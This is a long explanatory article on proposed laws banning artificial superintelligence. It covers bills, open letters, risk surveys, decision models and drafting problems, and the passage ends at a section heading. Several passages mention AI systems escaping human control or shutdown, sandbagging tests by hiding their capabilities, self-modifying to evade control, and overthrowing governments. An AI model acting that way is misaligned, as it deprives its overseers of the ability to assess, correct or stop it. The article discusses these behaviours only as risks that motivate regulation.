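# Legal Prohibition of Dangerous AI Systems

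## What it means to forbid a thinking machine

A legal prohibition of dangerous AI systems forbids people to build, keep, release or use certain machines because the lawmaker expects them to do more harm than good. Current proposals mainly concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that would greatly exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. By most accounts, nobody has built one yet. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed bills to prevent anyone from doing so, but no country has passed one.

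An AI system here means a computer program that does work that would otherwise require a person to think, such as answering questions, writing software or planning a series of steps. Developers train a modern system instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They run huge quantities of text and other data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Laws often use it as a stand-in for capability because developers can count operations before training but cannot measure abilities that early. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version of the US bill generally treats a system as "advanced" if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations.

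A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change with each generation. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Much of the case for a ban rests on that possibility. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sanders, the sponsor of the US bill, worried that a machine smarter than people "could act independently of human control".

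### Cannot and may not

Forbidding a machine means deciding that nobody may build it, which is different from finding that nature makes it impossible. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine, and mathematics rules out a program that could tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. These limits need no justification or enforcement, and they apply even to people who have never heard of them.

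A legal limit has none of these advantages. It stops people from doing something they could do, perhaps at a profit or to everyone's benefit, so it needs a reason, and for a machine that does not exist yet, that reason has to be based on a forecast.

A prohibition also needs a rule, because a developer has to know before starting work which machine the law forbids. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". Nobody could tell which drugs it covered.

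A legal prohibition also needs an enforcer, unlike the physical laws that rule out perpetual motion. It holds only as far as someone can detect breaches and act on them, including breaches in other countries.

The two claims are related in two ways. Someone who is certain that ASI is impossible has no reason to ban it, so supporters of a ban must think ASI is possible, or at least be unsure that it is impossible. Physical limits can also make a ban easier to enforce. If a machine needs a warehouse of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, inspectors know where to look, and a legislature can restrict the chips as well as the machine. The chips are then a precursor, which is a resource, skill or line of research that a law restricts because it leads towards the forbidden machine. Neither method would work for a machine that someone could build on a home computer.

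### Where a law can act, and in what form

A law can intervene at any of four points between the decision to make a machine and its effects on the world.

| Point | Everyday example | The same act with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Forging banknotes is a crime even if the forger never spends one | Running the training |
| Possessing | Great Britain forbids most people to keep a handgun at home, whether or not they fire it | Holding a copy of the weights |
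| Releasing | A Scottish dairy farmer may drink raw milk but may not sell it to the public | Selling access to the system, or publishing its weights |
| Using | A driver may own a very fast car but must keep to the speed limit in town | Setting the system to a task |

A building ban is a law that forbids developing a kind of machine, whatever its intended use. A use restriction allows the machine to exist but limits where, how or for what purposes people may use it.

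A ban on building AI systems stops harmless conduct along with the harmful, including the work of people who would have used the systems well. A restriction on use spares them, but it assumes that the danger arises only when somebody misuses the finished product. With AI that assumption is doubtful for two reasons. A model's weights are a computer file, and once a copy gets out, no rule on release can recover it. And a system that its makers cannot control is dangerous even while it runs on their own computers, before they have sold anything. People who worry about ordinary misuse therefore tend to ask for limits on use, while people who worry about loss of control tend to ask for limits on building.

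The rule can take three forms. A permanent ban has no end date, like the bans many countries have on asbestos in new houses. A moratorium ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. For example, a water company's ban on garden hoses lasts until the reservoirs recover. Licensing makes it unlawful to build or release a system without an authority's approval, as with planning permission for a house extension.

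In practice these forms overlap. A moratorium works as a permanent ban if nobody can meet its condition, and so does a licensing scheme if officials refuse every application. A later legislature can also repeal a "permanent" ban. Lawmakers can combine the forms too. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the US bill would forbid ASI permanently, halt work on other advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, and require the department's approval from then on. The ban on ASI would cover developing, acquiring, distributing and deploying it, which is nearly everything in the table above.

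### From *Erewhon* to the open letters

The idea of outlawing machines is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper to suggest that machines were evolving and might one day replace people. He expanded the idea into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has got rid of its machines. The narrator learns this when a magistrate finds his watch, confiscates it and sends him to prison. Possessing a machine there is a serious offence, and the only legal ones are broken and kept in a museum.

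In the fictional treatise behind the ban, the writer concedes that the machines of his day have little consciousness. But they are changing much faster than animals and plants, and since nobody can say where the change will end, he thinks it "safer to nip the mischief in the bud". An opponent replies that a machine is only an extra limb outside the body, but loses the argument. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after several years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen use, which they finally judge dangerous. The civil war over the machines kills about half the population, and the enemies of machinery fight it with newly invented weapons. Butler was writing comedy, so his story isn't evidence, but the dispute over the mangle fairly illustrates what happens when a legislature has to draw a line through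 a continuous history of improvement.

A century later, a computer scientist raised the question. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the start of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can, so a more capable computer would not answer his objection. These tasks included judging and caring for people, which he thought required a wisdom that nobody knew how to give a machine. But he objected mostly to certain uses of computers, and he appealed to his colleagues' consciences rather than to a legislature.

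Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, went further in an April 2000 essay in *Wired*. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics worried him more than earlier weapons because their products might copy themselves, so a single mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. He proposed "relinquishment", a building ban that includes precursors, under which people would give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and pursuing some of the knowledge that leads to them. Joy took the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents, and he accepted that each party would need some way to verify that the others were complying.

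Neither man drafted a law or campaigned for one. The first appeal to reach a mass public came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US-based nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has collected 31,810 signatures, including those of researchers and executives. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories cited human cloning, alteration of the human germline, gain-of-function research (giving a pathogen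 new abilities) and eugenics as precedents. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

No pause followed. A year later the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in equipment to train even larger systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Critics had faulted the letter for different reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the rule, saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates questioned enforcement, doubting that asking one group to stop would solve anything. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others disputed the reason for a pause because they thought talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer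 on AI risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

The letter did change the public debate. In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged in a joint declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to these events, because GPT-4 had alarmed many of the same people at the same time.

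On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The 2023 letter would have delayed the next model of every leading laboratory. The new statement is much easier to sign because it leaves existing products alone and concerns a machine that is still hypothetical. It sets no end date for the prohibition and does not specify who should impose it.

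More than 700 people had signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures within weeks and eventually 134,015. The names matter more than the total. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, alongside the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the institute's newsletter.

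The signatories do not all want the same law. In the remarks Hardin collected, Bengio treats the prohibition as a step towards advancing "safely" to superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it completely unnecessary, which sounds like support for a permanent ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first, which is close to licensing. The proposal's text ends the prohibition once stated conditions are met, so "moratorium" is the best name for it. But the signatures are much stronger evidence of wide unease than of agreement on a rule.

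In the institute's poll of Americans, published with the statement, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. These results do not support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because a person can dislike unregulated AI, or have no opinion, without having taken a view on superintelligence. The 64% figure is better evidence, though a campaigning organisation released it.

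### The position in December 2026

No country has a law in force that forbids building ASI. In the United States, Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced its counterpart in the House a day later. The Standard reports that both went to committee. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in the next Congress.

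In the United Kingdom, the member of parliament Alex Sobel has presented a private member's bill, meaning one without government backing. More than 70 members of the two houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills seldom become law against a government's wishes.

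The closest thing to an enacted ban is an ordinance that the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted for on 4 November 2026. Its supporters call it the first law to ban superintelligence. RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the measure, quotes the text, which forbids anyone to distribute superintelligence or deploy it to a resident or business in the city. The ordinance therefore restricts release but not development. The mayor had not yet signed it when the piece appeared on 9 November.

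Dave Rollo, the councillor who wrote the ordinance, told Indiana Public Media that the city cannot currently enforce it because experts disagree about what counts as superintelligence and when it will arrive. He also conceded that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day would make no difference to the company. He hopes hundreds of other cities will pass the same prohibition and force lawmakers at higher levels to take up the question.

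## When the risks of a machine would outweigh its benefits

Supporters of the bills and of the Bloomington ordinance think that superintelligence would not be worth the risk. A short calculation shows what someone has to believe to agree with them. Let B be the benefit to the world if the machine works as its makers intend, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of the catastrophe. B and L both measure a change from a world without the machine, so never building it counts as zero. The calculation assumes that a ban would stop everyone, including rivals, from building the machine.

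### Never, now or later

Building the machine brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. Its expected value is

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

Never building it is better only if this is below zero, which means

p > B/(B + L).

The fraction on the right is the highest risk worth taking. It is 50% if the loss would be as large as the benefit, 10% if nine times as large, and 1% if 99 times as large.

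Many supporters of a ban want a moratorium, which needs a different test. Suppose that lawmakers make everyone wait T years, that each year of waiting costs c, and that research in the meantime lowers the risk from p to q. Waiting is then worth B − q(B + L) − cT, and it beats building at once if

(p − q)(B + L) > cT.

A hypothetical machine has a benefit of 100 units and a possible loss of 400, so the highest risk worth taking is 20%. A ten-year moratorium loses 2 units a year. The table shows how the value of each option changes with the risk and the discount rate. Never building the machine is worth zero in every row.

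| Risk now (p) | Risk after ten years (q) | Discount rate | Build now | Wait, then build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0 | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| 10% | 7% | 0 | 50 | 45 | Build now |
| 25% | 10% | 0 | −25 | 30 | Wait |
| 25% | 20% | 0 | −25 | −20 | Never build |
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 50 | 42 | Build now |

A permanent ban is the best option only where the risk is high and research hardly lowers it. That row also meets the test for delay, since 5% of 500 is 25, which is more than the 20 lost by waiting. But the test only compares waiting with building at once, and here both are worse than never building the machine.

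Progress in safety matters as much as the starting risk. If p is 10%, waiting is better only if research brings the risk below 6%, and a moratorium without that research is a loss of 20. The discount rate, which reduces the value of later outcomes, can also reverse the answer. The benefit here begins when the machine is built, so any rate above about 1.6% a year makes building now the better choice.

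### How likely is the catastrophe?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Each respondent received one of three questions about the worst outcomes. The broadest was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only disasters resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered the broadest question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

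AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Answers varied widely. About a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more, and the quartiles in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* show that a quarter gave 1% or less.

The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one person in ten replied. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to answer. The team thinks it sampled too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it drew names from. Some current and former employees of those companies are much more worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on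 alignment (making systems pursue what their makers intend), puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if governments neither regulate nor coordinate a slowdown. But these people chose to speak out, so they may not be typical of their colleagues either.

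Estimates of the risk can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting who have good records on political events, and had them spend months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. At a public event at Harvard, the median answer was around 50%, but the audience was self-selected and the question specified "unimpeded" AI development.

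Even computer programs now have an opinion on record. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. I wouldn't

 count their agreement as confirmation, because the models learned from human writing, which very likely includes the earlier surveys.

Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 as the date when every occupation could be automated. Respondents who put two such similar events 56 years apart probably do not hold precise views about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and selection effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys in this field. Many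 skilled AI researchers have also had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

Two estimates of "10%" can also refer to different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. They defined catastrophe as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Combining that probability (p) with the loss (L) from human extinction would give a meaningless result.

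The surveys also do not measure exactly the p in the formula, the risk if somebody builds the machine. A researcher who answers 5% may think that ASI has only a 50% chance of ever existing, which would make the risk from building it 10%. Other respondents may give low answers because they expect governments to intervene, and those answers would be a poor argument against intervention.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

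In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no superintelligence has existed yet. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and counts of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers superintelligence. That leaves personal judgment, which deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record.

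Narayanan and Kapoor think that no forecasting record could be good enough. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone noticing. They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

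This is convincing as a criticism of the surveys. Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but says in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

It is less convincing as an argument against a ban. A government that lets companies build ASI is acting on the view that p is below B/(B + L), and it has no better evidence for that view than a government that bans ASI has for the opposite one. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. But that principle is harder to defend when the danger falls on billions of people who never agreed to it.

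The formula can still show how much the disagreement matters. With the superforecasters' probability of 0.38%, a permanent ban makes sense only if the loss would be more than about 260 times the benefit. With a probability of 10%, the loss would only have to be more than nine times the benefit.

### What a ban gives up

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the US bill "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He expects more capable AI to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He argues that the benefits are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks "remain speculative".

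This argument compares the tangible benefits of existing systems with the danger of ASI. A ban on ASI would not take those benefits away, so B should include only what ASI would add, which is as speculative as the danger. Castro's objection to the bill's pause on other advanced systems is stronger, because that pause would delay ordinary improvements and so raise c. He also wants safety research to continue alongside development. If he is right that researchers can lower the risk without a halt, the case for waiting is much weaker.

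In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) claims that B is much larger. He thinks ASI could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

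The comparison is fair, but 62 million is an upper limit on the number of lives lost to each year of delay. New treatments need trials, factories and clinics. Bostrom expects these to slow the medical benefits of systems just short of human-level AI, and they might also slow the benefits of ASI somewhat. Some of the benefit might also come without ASI. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader complained that the paper gives ordinary biotechnology too small a role, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer.

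Economic gains justify less risk than medical ones. The economist Charles Jones shows why in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes people 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Using the AI is worthwhile as long as the growth (10%) exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of life (1% × 6, or 6%). As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop using it.

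The point at which the risks outweigh the benefits depends on how quickly extra income adds less to people's wellbeing. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives, because they would then be risking their lives to gain more years of life, not just more money. A cure for ageing would therefore be a far stronger reason to risk extinction than lower household bills.

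### What a catastrophe would cost

People usually make dangerous technology safer by learning from accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, and engineers change the next plane. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction or a permanent loss of control. This irreversibility also gives delay a value that the formula leaves out. A government that waits can still decide to build later, or extend the ban if q turns out to be high, but it would lose both options by allowing a fatal machine.

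The size of L depends on whose lives count. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without ASI and would have 1,400 with ASI that doesn't kill them, which is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. B is then 1,360 years and L is 40, so B/(B + L) is about 97%. On these assumptions, building ASI would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

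That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If ASI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose that the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years. If it removes half each year, four years are enough. If it removes only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because people would die of other causes faster than the machine became safer. With a starting risk of 10% and progress of a tenth a year, there is no reason to wait either.

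A 3% discount rate lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven years, although discounting shortened the wait in the invented example above. Most of the benefit Bostrom counts lies centuries ahead, so discounting reduces the gain from launching sooner. The years that a failed launch would destroy are near, so they keep most of their value.

In his more detailed models, Bostrom usually favours a pause of months or a few years once the machine exists but before its makers deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the machine itself. This points to restricting release rather than banning building. It would work only if the makers could hold a finished ASI safely while they test it, which many supporters of a building ban doubt.

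Critics have attacked the choice to count only existing people. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that this choice settles the answer in advance, because a generation that cares only about itself will gamble almost anything on a chance of immortality. Others pointed out that existing people care about their children and about humanity's future, and that some outcomes might be worse than death. Bostrom replied that this view is not his final position and that he was working out one part of a more complex ethics. He also thinks it describes what governments do more accurately than a theory that gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

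An average can also hide how unevenly benefits and harms are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to mean the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. On that reading, a machine would pass the 97% test even if it were certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and gave the other four 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would vote to launch such a machine. Bostrom says that his models are not a policy recommendation, and this case shows why they should not be.

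His earlier work reaches almost the opposite conclusion by counting future people. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) calculates how many lives the galaxies around us could support. Every second of delay in settling them loses an enormous number of possible lives, but this is a tiny fraction of the total because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Since extinction would lose all of those lives, cutting its risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

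Even then, waiting is risky, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Under the model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by more than the risk of dying out from other causes that year. The author was surprised at how easily a remaining risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

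Discounting the future would shrink these totals. At 3% a year, a life 200 years from now counts for about 1/370 of a life today. Economists use such rates for money, but many philosophers reject them for lives, and the mathematician Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Someone can also care about future generations without counting every possible person. The loss of all human history and everything people hoped to pass on would make L much larger than 40 years per head.

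Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take that side in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about ASI, and they call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They note that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as nuclear accidents that would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a good argument about L, but it leaves out B, which may be much larger for ASI than for a nuclear power station if ASI could cure ageing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities. They want to postpone ASI, possibly for decades, and keep today's safe applications.

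Many researchers also want a delay. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Acting without a probability

If nobody can estimate p, lawmakers may want a rule that does not need it. The best known is the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio environmental summit, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This only removes an excuse for doing nothing. A stronger version, drawn up by scientists and campaigners at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, requires those who want to carry out a risky activity to prove that it is safe. Applied to ASI, this version comes close to what the *Statement on Superintelligence*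 calls for.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle contradicts itself. A regulator who holds back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. If the principle forbids every step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice vivid new dangers and overlook familiar ones. Forbidding ASI also carries risks, including deaths that ASI might have prevented and harms that the ban itself would cause.

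Sunstein thinks some precaution can be reasonable when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. In such cases, he accepts choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, set out conditions for using this rule. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, the bad outcomes must be realistic and unacceptable, and people must care relatively little about what they could gain by taking the risk.

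Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the condition that probabilities be unavailable, so it may help the case for a ban, which they oppose. They would probably object that the danger is not realistic enough to count, and they compare it with an alien landing. That comparison is weak because, unlike an alien landing, ASI is something several companies are trying to bring about. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Someone who expects modest benefits can easily accept maximin, but a person dying of an illness that ASI might cure has a great deal to lose by accepting it.

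### Machines that might suffer

The risks discussed so far are to people. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban to protect machines from suffering. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Scientists and philosophers would use the time to find out which kinds of machine could suffer, and would refine the moratorium as they learned more, possibly ending it early or extending it.

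Metzinger suggests that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a sense of itself, has states that feel bad to it, and cannot see those states as products of its own workings. A developer could create such a system by accident and fail to recognise its suffering. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could produce millions of suffering machines.

A conscious system need not be very intelligent, so a ban on artificial superintelligence could miss it. It could also suffer while being perfectly obedient and profitable, so research on keeping control of AI would not lower the probability of such suffering. The machine would bear this harm, while its owners and users received the benefits.

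Some scientists, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, doubt that a computer can be conscious, because they think consciousness depends on being a living body. If they are right, there is no machine suffering for the moratorium to prevent. Metzinger's argument requires only a real possibility that they are wrong, but it then faces Sunstein's objection, because the research he would stop might have benefited people, who certainly can suffer. Conscious machines might also have good lives. A ban would prevent those lives too, so it is justified only if avoiding suffering matters more than creating happiness, or if bad lives are much more likely than good ones.

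The hardest problem is deciding what the ban covers. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody can say which projects "knowingly risk" it. A narrow reading would catch only the few laboratories that openly try to build conscious machines, while a broad one could stop most work on advanced AI, possibly including experiments that would help produce a test. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas therefore proposed principles for responsible research in 2025 instead of a general halt. They would prioritize understanding and detecting machine consciousness, and allow attempts to create it only if the work contributes to that understanding and has safeguards against suffering.

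## Defining the forbidden machine

Metzinger's moratorium lacks an agreed test for the machines it would forbid. A ban on ASI has a timing problem, because people can confirm that a machine has superhuman abilities only by testing it once it has been built. If a law defines ASI purely by what it can do, nobody can prove a breach until the machine exists, which is too late if the machine might escape its makers' control.

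Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's average accuracy, but not which particular skills it will gain. Even tests on a finished model can miss abilities that users discover months later, when they write better instructions or connect the model to other software. Nobody can safely test whether a machine is able to overthrow a government. A system might also do badly on tests on purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill in the US Congress, lists "hiding its true capabilities" as a form of scheming.

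A drafter can therefore define the forbidden machine by its dangerous abilities, which appear late, or by something that comes earlier, such as the amount of computation. Inspectors can measure computation, but it is harmless in itself. Most recent texts use both.

### The clauses side by side

The UK wording comes from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI is a campaign group that works with legislators on bans of this kind.

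The US bill changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September 2026, used broader wording than their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced S. 2938 a year earlier. It would set up a testing programme, not ban ASI, so testers would use its definition only to know what to look for. The last definition in the table comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

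| Text | Which machines the definition covers |
|---|---|
| UK bill | A system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| US bill, summary of 3 September 2026 | A system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
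| US bill, release of 23 September 2026 | A system that "exceeds" human cognitive performance across most domains, or that can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| S. 2938 (2025) | A system that can work alone for long periods towards broad goals, and can match or exceed people in most domains, and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control; or one that someone could easily modify to do all of this |
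| Aguirre (2025) | A system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people |

Two existing machines make useful test cases. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence far faster than laboratory scientists can determine it, but it cannot write a letter or plan a journey. A ban on ASI ought not to cover AlphaFold, and it probably shouldn't cover Astra either, since the campaign for a ban has concentrated on a machine that nobody has built yet.

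### Better than which people?

The 3 September summary very likely covers Astra. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT had already "reached parity with typical humans across a wide variety of tasks". If he was right, those systems matched people across "a broad range" of tasks 18 months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and a permanent ban with that wording would have outlawed products that hundreds of millions of people were using.

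The later release is narrower because it drops "match" and requires the machine to exceed people in "most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text similarly. But neither version specifies which people the machine must exceed. If a court used a hundred university subjects as its list of domains, a model that barely passed every exam would outperform a typical adult in most of them, because the adult would fail nearly all the exams. The same model might do worse than the best specialist in nearly every subject, so Astra's legality could depend on which comparison the court chose.

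The list of domains is just as open to interpretation. A court could count mathematics as one domain or as thirty, and it would have to decide whether comforting a child is a cognitive task. Aguirre raises the same objection to the phrase "human-level AI", asking "which humans, and at which capabilities is it human level?"

None of these readings covers AlphaFold, because it works in one domain. But they also exclude a system that is superhuman only at breaking into computers, which could do great damage. The bill's disempowerment test is meant for such cases, since it does not compare the system with people. The wording of that test changed too. The summary included "undermining" the US government, while the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is better, because a system that floods social media with convincing lies might undermine a government without being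 anywhere near superintelligent.

### Power over the state

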